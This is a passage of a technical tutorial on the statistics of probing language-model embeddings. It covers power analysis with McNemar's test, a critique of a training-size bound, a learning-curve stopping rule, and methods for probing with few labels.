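These numbers assume that both probes classify the same sentences. If an experimenter tested them on two separate sets, detecting the difference between 70% and 73% accuracy would take about 3,550 sentences for each probe. Using the same sentences reduces the number needed because two probes usually fail on many of the same hard ones, and those shared failures cancel out in the comparison.

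SentEval's 10,000 test sentences are enough to detect a gap of about 1.25 points if the probes disagree on 20% of them. With Conneau and colleagues' MLP, translation training improved bigram shift by 3.1 points, well above that limit. With logistic regression, they saw a gain of 0.9 points, and a true gap of that size would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance.

Comparing many encoders takes more test data. Seven encoders form 21 pairs, so even if all were equally good, we would expect about one pair to look significantly different at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 21, which raises the number of test sentences needed to detect a 3-point gap from about 1,740 to about 3,340.

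The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent. Ten sentences from one template or passage may all be easy for the same probe, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated sentences.

### Small test sets exaggerate the gaps they find

A significant result from a small test set can still be misleading. Suppose the true gap is one point, the probes disagree on 20% of sentences, and the test set has 1,742 sentences. The observed gap must then be at least 2.1 points to be significant, which happens only about 15% of the time. The significant gaps are on average about 2.7 times the true one. Card and colleagues call this exaggeration a Type-M error (M for magnitude). They also warn of Type-S errors, in which a significant difference has the wrong sign.

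Test sets in language research were often too small in 2020. "With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility", published that year, estimated that only 46% of the published accuracy comparisons it collected from GLUE, a popular benchmark, had at least 80% power. One GLUE task, MRPC, had 1,725 test items, enough to detect an improvement of about 1.6 points over the best model of the time, but the improvements papers claimed on it averaged 0.6 points.

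### Estimating power by simulation

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for any test and makes the assumptions explicit. For two probes, the procedure is:

1. Assume a gap and a disagreement rate. With 3 points and 20%, only A is right on 11.5% of sentences, only B is right on 8.5%, and the probes are both right or both wrong on the remaining 80%.
2. Draw an imaginary test set of the planned size from those three probabilities.
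3. Run McNemar's test on it, and note whether the result is significant and favours A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The share of significant results that favour A, out of all repetitions, is the estimated power.

Experimenters can estimate the disagreement rate from development data. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates of pairs of models on development data and on test data. The assumed gap should be the smallest one that would matter to the experimenter. Using the gap observed in the finished experiment gives post-hoc power, which Card and colleagues advise against because it only restates the p-value.

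### Repeating the experiment with other training sets

McNemar's test compares two particular trained probes. A significant result is evidence that probe A would beat probe B on new sentences of the same kind. It doesn't show that A's encoder would do better again if the experimenter drew another training set, although most researchers who run probing studies want to make that claim.

Suppose an experimenter repeats a comparison with five training sets and gets gaps of +4, +3, −1, +5 and +1 points. With a large test set, McNemar's test could make the first gap look conclusive. But the average over the five runs is 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.1, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.4 and includes zero. More test sentences wouldn't narrow this interval much, because the variation comes from training. The experimenter needs more training sets, or larger ones that give less variable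 results.

### From a pilot to a training size

Training size is harder to plan because it changes the gap between the two probes' error rates. Zhu and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that starts with a pilot, in which the experimenter trains both probes on a small dataset and measures this gap.

The method then uses a generalisation bound, a formula for how much worse a trained probe can be than the best probe in its family. Zhu and colleagues set this bound to half the observed gap and solve for the training size. If the best probes for two encoders differ by 10 points, and each trained probe scores less than 5 points below the best probe for its encoder, the trained probes must rank the encoders in the same order.

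Limiting each error to half the gap is cautious. A trained probe can't outperform the best probe in its family on the whole population of sentences, so both errors go in the same direction, and a limit equal to the full gap would also preserve the order. The larger limit would cut the recommended training size to a quarter.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues use power analysis to check whether the recommended size is large enough to tell the two setups apart. The table shows the smallest training and test sizes at which they reported at least 80% power, next to the range of training sizes their method recommended from pilots of different sizes. The first two comparisons use logistic regression, and the last two use BERT.

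| Comparison | Task | Enough power at (training / test) | Recommended training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a corrupted BERT | Bigram shift | 1,024 / 256 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 16,384 / 4,096 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| LR and MLP | Sentence length | 12,288 / 3,072 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| LR and MLP | Bigram shift | Not reached at 65,536 / 16,384 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

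The corrupted BERT was a copy trained for 200 steps on sentences with scrambled words. It scored about 13 points lower than the original in most pilots, so the difference was easy to detect. About 1,000 training sentences were enough, but three of the five pilots led to a recommendation of around 22,000.

The gap between BERT and GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors, was mostly 3 to 5 points on tense. The recommendation of 4.6 million came from a pilot with 4,096 test sentences, in which the gap averaged only 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute such jumps to training runs that ended with a poor probe. A few bad runs can greatly change the recommended size because it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The highest recommendation is 29 times the lowest and far exceeds the size of any SentEval task.

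Even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish logistic regression from the MLP on bigram shift. Zhu and colleagues call the recommendations for this comparison meaningless. The result suggests that any consistent difference between the two probes is small, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good. If the probes disagreed on 20% of sentences, a test set of that size would usually detect a gap of one point.

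### How noise in the pilot affects the recommendation

The largest pilot for that last comparison still had an average gap of 1.3 points, probably because Zhu and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps, ignoring which probe was ahead. If the MLP is ahead by 1.3 points in one run and logistic regression is ahead by 1.3 in the next, the average absolute gap is 1.3 points, but the average difference is zero.

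This problem is worst in small pilots. If classifiers trained on two equally good encoders disagree on 20% of sentences, a test set of 64 sentences will show an average absolute gap of about 4.5 points by chance. The BERT and GloVe pilot of that size showed a gap of 3.4 points, so it would have been weak evidence that the encoders differed. An experimenter should keep the sign of each gap when averaging over runs, and check that the average is clearly different from zero before using it for planning.

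### Training and test data that grow together

Zhu and colleagues always used four training sentences for every test sentence, so the training and test sets grew together. When power rose with dataset size, the cause could have been better-trained probes, a more precise test, or both.

Test size alone could explain much of the pattern. Connor's formula does not use the training data, but its estimates fall within the ranges where power became adequate. Assuming 20% disagreement, it gives about 90 test sentences for a 13-point gap. In the comparison with the corrupted BERT, power became adequate when the test set grew from 64 to 256 sentences. For a 3.5-point gap, typical of BERT and GloVe, the formula gives about 1,280 sentences, and power became adequate between 1,024 and 4,096.

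Zhu and colleagues also compared GloVe embeddings with copies that had random noise added. On tense, detecting noise with a variance of 0.1 at 80% power took 1,024 test sentences, and detecting noise with a variance of 0.03 took up to 16,384. Less noise presumably means a smaller gap, which takes a larger test set to detect whatever the training size. A study would have to keep the test set fixed and vary only the training set to find out how many training sentences a comparison needs.

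### An error in the bound

The recommended training sizes also rest on a miscount. The bound applies to a family with a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of possible classifiers, and its derivation is short. For one fixed classifier, the probability that its error rate on $n$ training sentences differs from its true error rate by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The probability that this happens to any classifier in the family is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large. Call the acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. If no classifier is off by more than $t$, the one with the lowest training error is at most $2t$ worse than the best one. Writing $\epsilon$ for $2t$ gives

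$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

The bound depends on the number of classifiers in the family only through its logarithm, as does the simpler bound in MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, which assumes that some classifier in the family makes no errors.

For two classes, logistic regression on $D$ dimensions has $D+1$ weights, counting the intercept. A computer typically stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which can take $2^{32}$ values. Every value of one weight can occur with every value of the others, so there are $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ possible classifiers. In the preprint of their study, Zhu and colleagues instead give $2^{32}\times(D+1)$, which would be right if only one weight at a time could vary while the others stayed fixed.

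The table shows the effect of correcting the count. Both columns use a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, which reproduces the published recommendations to within rounding.

| Quantity | With $2^{32}\times(D+1)$ | With $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, BERT | 28.8 | 17,057 |
| Permitted error with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 training sentences | .039 | 1.67 |
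| Training sentences for BERT and the corrupted BERT, gap of .1313 | About 22,000 | About 7.9 million |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.67 gives no information. The corrected requirement of 7.9 million sentences is almost 8,000 times the number that was enough in the experiment.

With the original count, the type of probe also barely affects the estimate. The MLP in the study had 15,401 weights and logistic regression had 769, yet the formula gives a training set only 6% larger for the MLP. With the correct count, it gives one about 20 times as large.

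Zhu and colleagues keep the rule of half the gap in their conference poster. They also repeat the corrupted-BERT example and say that the recommended sizes give enough statistical power.

Even with the corrected count, the bound isn't useful for planning, because it has to hold for any data. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that such bounds ignore the distribution the data came from. They don't account for the fact that embeddings of similar sentences often lie close together, or that a penalty on large weights rules out most of the combinations in the count. The bound given earlier for regularised logistic regression at least avoids counting weights.

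### What is still useful in the method

The miscount doesn't affect the power analysis or Zhu and colleagues' practical conclusion that many comparisons need far less data than the largest probing datasets contain, since neither depends on the bound.

The recommended training sizes are no longer guaranteed, but they can still serve as a rough rule of thumb. For BERT-sized embeddings, the original formula amounts to about 380 divided by the square of the gap, expressed as a fraction, or 38,000 training sentences for a gap of 10 points. In the three comparisons in the table where Zhu and colleagues could detect a difference, the formula gave more sentences than were needed, usually at least ten times as many. For gaps of 3 points or less, it gives more than 400,000. Few experimenters could label that many sentences, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they would need to.

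The rule also can't be used to predict whether two learning curves will cross, because it uses the pilot gap as an estimate of the final one. If the curves cross between the pilot size and the final size, the rule could give a training size at which the pilot gap doesn't exist, even if the bound were correct and tight.

### A procedure for choosing both sizes

The following procedure uses power analysis to set the test size and a learning curve to set the training size. It requires no assumption about the number of possible classifiers.

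1. **Choose the smallest gap that matters.** Do this before labelling, and base it on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If a 1-point lead wouldn't change anyone's choice of encoder, there is no reason to pay for a test set that can detect one.
2. **Run a pilot.** Train both probes on a few hundred sentences and measure how often they disagree on about 400 others. If they disagree on 20% of these, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. For a 3-point gap, that means between 1,390 and 2,090 test sentences, and it is safer to plan for the higher number.
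3. **Set aside the test set.** Use separate development sentences for all decisions along the way, including when to stop adding training data. The development set should be about as large as the test set, or chance could easily move the gap by a point or more.
4. **Draw nested subsamples.** Shuffle the remaining labelled sentences and take the first 1,000, the first 2,000, the first 4,000 and so on, keeping the class proportions equal. Each set contains the previous one, so the only change between sizes is the added sentences. Use the same sets for every encoder.
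5. **Repeat with several shuffles and seeds.** Five shuffles give a first idea of how much the result depends on which sentences the probe saw. An MLP also needs several random seeds at each size, but logistic regression with a penalty usually doesn't.
6. **Plot a learning curve for each encoder.** Include an untrained encoder, and choose the strength of the penalty again at every size. Record the gap between encoders within each shuffle, with its sign, as well as the average scores.
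7. **Double the training data until the comparison settles.** Stop when the ranking has stayed the same and the gap has changed by less than a chosen margin over two doublings in a row. A third of the smallest gap that matters is a reasonable margin.

The invented results below illustrate the stopping rule for two encoders, with a smallest relevant gap of 3 points and a margin of 1 point. A positive gap means that encoder B scores higher.

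| Training sentences | Encoder A (%) | Encoder B (%) | Gap (points) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.0 | 64.5 | −1.5 | – |
| 2,000 | 69.0 | 69.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 71.0 | 73.8 | +2.8 | 2.3 |
| 8,000 | 72.2 | 75.8 | +3.6 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 72.9 | 76.8 | +3.9 | 0.3 |

The experimenter can stop at 16,000 labels because the difference between the two encoders' scores has barely changed since 8,000, although both scores are still rising slightly. Someone who needed each encoder's accuracy would apply the same rule to each curve separately, and might need more labels. The stopping point depends on the encoders and the task, so it could differ from the 10,000 labels that Eger and colleagues recommended. The same rule works for codelength per label if the block boundaries stay the same as the data grow.

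Under this rule, the experimenter stops when the gap is steady on the development set, not when it becomes significant. Card and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps collecting data until a test is significant will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no difference. An experimenter who waits for a steady gap may well stop with a gap of zero. The experimenter then runs McNemar's test on the untouched test set.

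The spread between shuffles becomes less informative as the training set approaches the size of the labelled pool, because the runs agree partly as a result of sharing data. With a pool of 16,000 labelled sentences, two random training sets of 8,000 share about half their sentences, and all training sets of 16,000 contain the same sentences. Where labels are easy to get, using a pool several times larger than the largest training set avoids this problem.

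No stopping rule can exclude a change at untested training sizes. A gap that shrinks by 0.9 points with every doubling passes the test above, but at that rate a 3.6-point lead would disappear after four more doublings. The experimenter should look at the direction of the changes as well as their size, and continue if the gap keeps moving the same way without slowing down. If the labels run out first, the ranking holds only for the training sizes tested, and the learning curves should appear next to it.

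## Probing with a few hundred or a few thousand labels

There are often far too few labels for a probe's learning curve to level off. Many languages have no parser to label sentences automatically, and some properties need an expert to label every example. The experimenter then has to decide how to use the available labels and how much to claim from the result.

According to *Universal and Independent* (2022), the word-probing suite LINSPECTOR covers 15 tasks in 24 languages. Each task has about 7,000 training items, compared with SentEval's 100,000. More recently, *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) used LINSPECTOR to probe for properties such as tense, voice and gender in each layer of models that process text as images.

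Test sets can be far smaller. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* includes a task in which the probe predicts the topic of a news article. In Luganda, the best layers of the seven language models scored between 61.82% and 77.27%. All seven scores are whole multiples of 1/110, so the test set probably had 110 articles. If so, the top model's lead of 2.7 points over the next two amounts to three articles. Even if two probes disagreed on only those three, chance alone would favor the same probe on all three a quarter of the time.

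Luganda was also the only language in which accuracy varied a lot between layers, and at some layers it fell below that of an untrained network. The paper offers no firm explanation. With 110 articles, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 70% is about 8.6 points either way, so chance could explain a good part of the variation.

### Fewer labels than dimensions

The internal vectors of current language models often have more dimensions than an experimenter has labels. For example, those of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained logistic regression on such vectors to predict whether a model needs to call an external tool, using between 90 and 900 labelled examples. The table shows the AUROC on test data.

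| Model | 90 labels | 225 labels | 450 labels | 900 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | .813 | .872 | .880 | .894 |
| Qwen3-4B | .894 | .926 | .936 | .948 |
| Qwen3-14B | .882 | .929 | .937 | .957 |
| Qwen3-32B | .887 | .926 | .942 | .952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .823 | .885 | .914 | .927 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .826 | .908 | .916 | .936 |

All six models have more than 900 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem an unpenalised linear probe could have fitted any labelling of these training sets. The probes still did far better than chance with 90 labels, so a probe can work with fewer labels than dimensions when the property is easy to read from the embeddings.

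Ninety labels were enough to show that the information is there, but they gave a poor estimate of how much easier it is to read in one model than in another. Qwen3-4B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 0.068 with 90 labels but by only 0.012 with 900. The order of the top three models also reverses, although their scores are so close that this may be chance.

### Five classifiers on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of probing under difficult conditions. They collected 113 two-class tasks, from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline came from the front page, and probed the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared five classifiers: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (PCA regression), nearest neighbours, boosted trees and MLPs. Each had ten possible settings.

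With balanced classes and up to 1,024 labels, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. Its AUROC depended heavily on the task, reaching 1.000 on "living room" but 0.695 on a set of true and false common-sense statements.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder by cutting the training set to as few as 2 examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. They mainly wanted to know whether it would help to build probes on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. On average, these probes did worse than plain logistic regression under all three conditions.

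The study provides less evidence on how the five ordinary classifiers compare with one another when labels are scarce or unbalanced, because it reports the test score of only the classifier with the best validation score on each task. When labels are noisy, the validation labels are noisy too, so the study skips this selection and compares only logistic regression with a sparse-autoencoder probe. The evidence that logistic regression beats boosted trees or MLPs is therefore more direct for 1,024 labels than for 20.

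The way they chose settings had to change with the number of labels:

| Labels | How the researchers chose settings |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Best score on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Cross-validation with six parts |
| More than 128 | 80% for training, 20% for validation |

At the smallest sizes, most methods had perfect validation scores, so validation couldn't tell them apart. For example, with two held-out examples, one from each class, AUROC depends only on which one the probe ranks higher, so it can only be 0 or 1 unless they tie.

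The accuracy advantage of TabPFN, a newer kind of classifier, also depends on the number of labels. TabPFN is a network trained in advance on synthetic tables, and it classifies new data without further training. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight other classifiers on frozen image, text and audio embeddings, using 5 to 1,000 labels per class. TabPFN gave the most trustworthy probabilities overall, which would matter for codelength. Its advantage in accuracy appeared mainly with at least 50 labels per class and at most 32 dimensions, and shrank when labels were scarce.

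### Benchmarks that use 8 to 16 labels per class

The most widely used comparisons of text embeddings rely on very small training sets. The benchmark *MTEB* (2022) scores embeddings on many practical tasks, and *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extends it to over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages. For an ordinary classification task, the benchmark draws 8 to 16 labelled texts per class, trains logistic regression on their embeddings for at most 100 iterations, and measures performance on the test set. It does this ten times. When a text can have several labels, it uses a nearest-neighbours classifier with 8 examples of each label.

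Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether smaller datasets preserve the ranking of models. For clustering tasks, encoding only 4% of the texts gave rankings whose Spearman correlation with the original rankings averaged 0.96. Replacing every task in the English benchmark with a version that needs less computation gave a correlation of 0.97. Neither check varied the number of labels per class, so the results don't show whether encoders would rank the same with 16 labels per class as with 1,000.

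Noisy scores on single tasks matter less in a benchmark that averages over many. If chance typically moves the gap between two encoders by 3 points on one task, it moves the average gap over 100 independent tasks by only 0.3. A probing study of tense in one language can't average over many tasks in this way. Averaging also can't correct a bias that all the tasks share, such as an advantage for encoders whose information a classifier can learn to extract from few labels.

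One of the benchmark's quality checks would also suit small probing studies. Contributors had to run two models on every new task. If either score was close to chance or nearly perfect, or if the two scores were roughly equal, someone examined the task for mistakes before deciding whether to include it.

### Regularisation

A penalty on large weights is the simplest remedy for having more dimensions than labels. With the usual squared penalty, the weights of logistic regression always have the form

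$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the training embeddings. Any part of $w$ at right angles to all of them would leave the training predictions unchanged and only increase the penalty, so the best solution has no such part. A probe trained on 300 sentences therefore uses at most 300 directions, however long the embedding is. This also shows the limit of the remedy. If the property lies mostly in directions that the 300 sentences don't cover, no penalty will find it.

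The exact strength of the penalty may not matter much. On the tool-calling task, performance was stable for penalties from 10 to 10,000 and fell modestly at 1 and 100,000. But the right range depends on the scale of the embeddings and the number of labels. In scikit-learn, the setting `C` multiplies the sum of the losses, so going from 90 to 900 labels with the same `C` makes the penalty about ten times weaker relative to the average loss.

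Tuning also requires labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed their settings in advance for their main results, because someone with so few positive examples has none to set aside for tuning. An experimenter with few labels in another language could choose the penalty on an English version of the task, using the same encoder and the same number of labels.

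### Dimension reduction

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the embedding's dimensions with fewer, new ones, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between sentences as possible. This can work well because text embeddings tend to vary mainly along relatively few directions, as *Modular Multimodal Classification Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. In that study, PCA substantially improved the results of TabICL, a classifier similar to TabPFN, on text embeddings.

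PCA fitted on $n$ sentences gives at most $n-1$ components, as *RoFE* (2026) points out for a setting with 10 to 100 labels per class and at least 768 dimensions. Keeping all $n-1$ does not change logistic regression with a squared penalty, because its weights already lie in the space those components span. PCA changes that probe only when it discards or rescales components.

Discarding components can remove the information being probed for, because PCA doesn't use the labels. If topic and length account for most of the variation between sentences and word order for very little, the first 50 components may contain almost nothing about word order. A probe for word order would then fail even though the full embedding contains that information.

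The experimenter should fit PCA without the test sentences, as Zhang and colleagues did. In cross-validation, this means fitting PCA again for every split. The experimenter can also fit PCA on extra unlabelled sentences, which may be plentiful even in a language with few labels.

The damage is much worse if the experimenter uses the labels to select dimensions before splitting the data. With 200 sentences, labels assigned by coin toss, and embeddings of 4,096 independent dimensions, about 19 dimensions will correlate with the labels above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance. A probe cross-validated on only those dimensions will score around 80%, even though the labels are random. Selecting the dimensions using only the training data in each split brings the score back to about 50%.

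### Fewer classes and better-chosen labels

Merging or dropping classes gives the probe more examples of each remaining class, but it changes what the probe tests. A probe that separates past from present tense doesn't show whether the encoder distinguishes two kinds of past tense. The chance level also changes, so the experimenter has to use the same reduced task for every encoder and language.

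For a fixed number of labels, equal classes are usually best. A linear probe depends largely on the difference between the two class averages, and the sampling variance of that difference is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 100 of each, this is 0.020. With 10 and 190, it is 0.105, about five times as large.

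If negative examples take no extra effort to collect, it is a mistake to discard them to balance the classes. With 10 positives, going from 10 negatives to 1,750 halves the variance, which is as good as having 20 of each. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on language-model vectors by detecting spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. They weighted the rarer class more heavily when training their linear probes, and tested on balanced sets.

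They also had a language model write additional spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives to ten or twenty times the original number made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to one another. A language model is likely to write worse examples in a language that is rare in its training data, so someone who speaks the language should check them.

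Changing the class ratio of the training set can also change how encoders rank, as Eger and colleagues found in English. A comparison between languages should therefore use the same ratio for every language.

When expert time is limited, it is best used on the test labels, because errors in them limit the score of even a perfect probe. If a quarter of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a probe that is right 90% of the time will have a measured accuracy of only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. Error rates this high do occur. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, an established dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, though linguists may agree with the dataset in some of those cases.

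### Why cross-validated scores have wide error bars

Suppose a probe classifies 80% of 200 test sentences correctly. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 5.5 points either way. The probe's true accuracy could easily be 75% or 85%. Halving the interval takes 800 test sentences.

Cross-validation avoids setting aside a separate test set. With 200 labelled sentences split into five equal parts, the experimenter trains a probe on four parts (160 sentences), tests it on the fifth (40), and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The score is based on 200 test sentences, so its interval is about as wide as it would be with a separate test set of that size. It may be wider, because any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes.

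Repeating the procedure with new random splits is worthwhile because a single split can give an unusually high score by chance. But ten repetitions produce 2,000 predictions about the same 200 sentences. Treating these as 2,000 independent tests would give an interval of ±1.8 points, about a third of the correct width.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores also biases the result upward. Suppose ten settings are all truly 70% accurate, and the experimenter compares them on 40 validation sentences. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 81% on average. Real settings make similar mistakes, so the inflation is smaller but still present. Reporting only a model's best layer inflates results in the same way, and a model with 24 layers has more scores to choose from than one with 10.

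Kantamneni and Engels describe making this mistake in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Their sparse-autoencoder probes at first seemed to outperform other methods on some very noisy datasets, but they had picked the best method by its test score. When they picked by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably identify the better method, and they concluded that the apparent improvements were probably due to chance.

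Nested cross-validation removes this bias. Within each training part, a second round of cross-validation chooses the settings, and the outer test part provides only the score. It doesn't improve the choice of settings, though. With 50 labels, the inner round may choose almost at random, and a sensible fixed setting could do just as well.

### Keeping the same words out of training and test

To stop a probe from predicting tense by memorizing verbs, the experimenter can put all sentences with the same main verb in the same cross-validation fold, whether the verb appears as "go" or "went". Not every word can be separated this way, but only words that could reveal the label need to be.

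This split is harder on the probe, and it exposes how little independent data there is. Suppose the 200 sentences contain only 20 main verbs, with ten sentences each, and the probe tends to get all the sentences with a given verb right or all of them wrong. If the correlation between two sentences with the same verb is 0.3, the 200 sentences carry as much information as

$$\frac{200}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.3} \approx 54$$

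independent ones. The interval around 80% then grows from 5.5 points either way to almost 11. Labelling 200 sentences with 200 different verbs would have been a better use of the same effort.

### What a small study can still show

With few labels, a probe's success is easier to interpret than its failure. If a probe trained on 300 sentences clearly beats chance on unfamiliar words, the embedding contains information related to the property and 300 labels are enough to extract some of it, a conclusion that more labels wouldn't change. To check that the score isn't luck, the experimenter can retrain the probe 1,000 times, shuffling the training labels each time. If fewer than 50 of these runs score at least as high on the test set, the result is significant at the 5% level. Any claim about what the encoder learned still requires a comparison with averaged word vectors or an untrained encoder.

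A small study can also establish a large difference between two encoders if it repeats the comparison with several training sets, though only for the number of labels it used. It usually can't establish small differences or reliably rank several similar encoders.

A near-chance score is much weaker evidence. If a probe gets 53% on 200 test sentences in a two-class task, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 60%, so even this probe may have learned something. A probe trained on ten times as many labels might do far better on the same embeddings.

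When a probe trained on few labels fails, an experimenter can judge how much the failure means by repeating the experiment on a task where the probe is known to succeed with more labels. Suppose a probe for subject number fails in Georgian with 300 labels. The experimenter can draw 300 sentences from the English task, train the same kind of probe on the same multilingual encoder, and repeat this 20 times. If the probe often fails in English too, although it succeeds there with 100,000 labels, the Georgian result is almost no evidence about the encoder. If it succeeds in English every time, the Georgian failure is stronger evidence that the embeddings lack the property, although subject number may take more examples to learn in a language with richer inflection.
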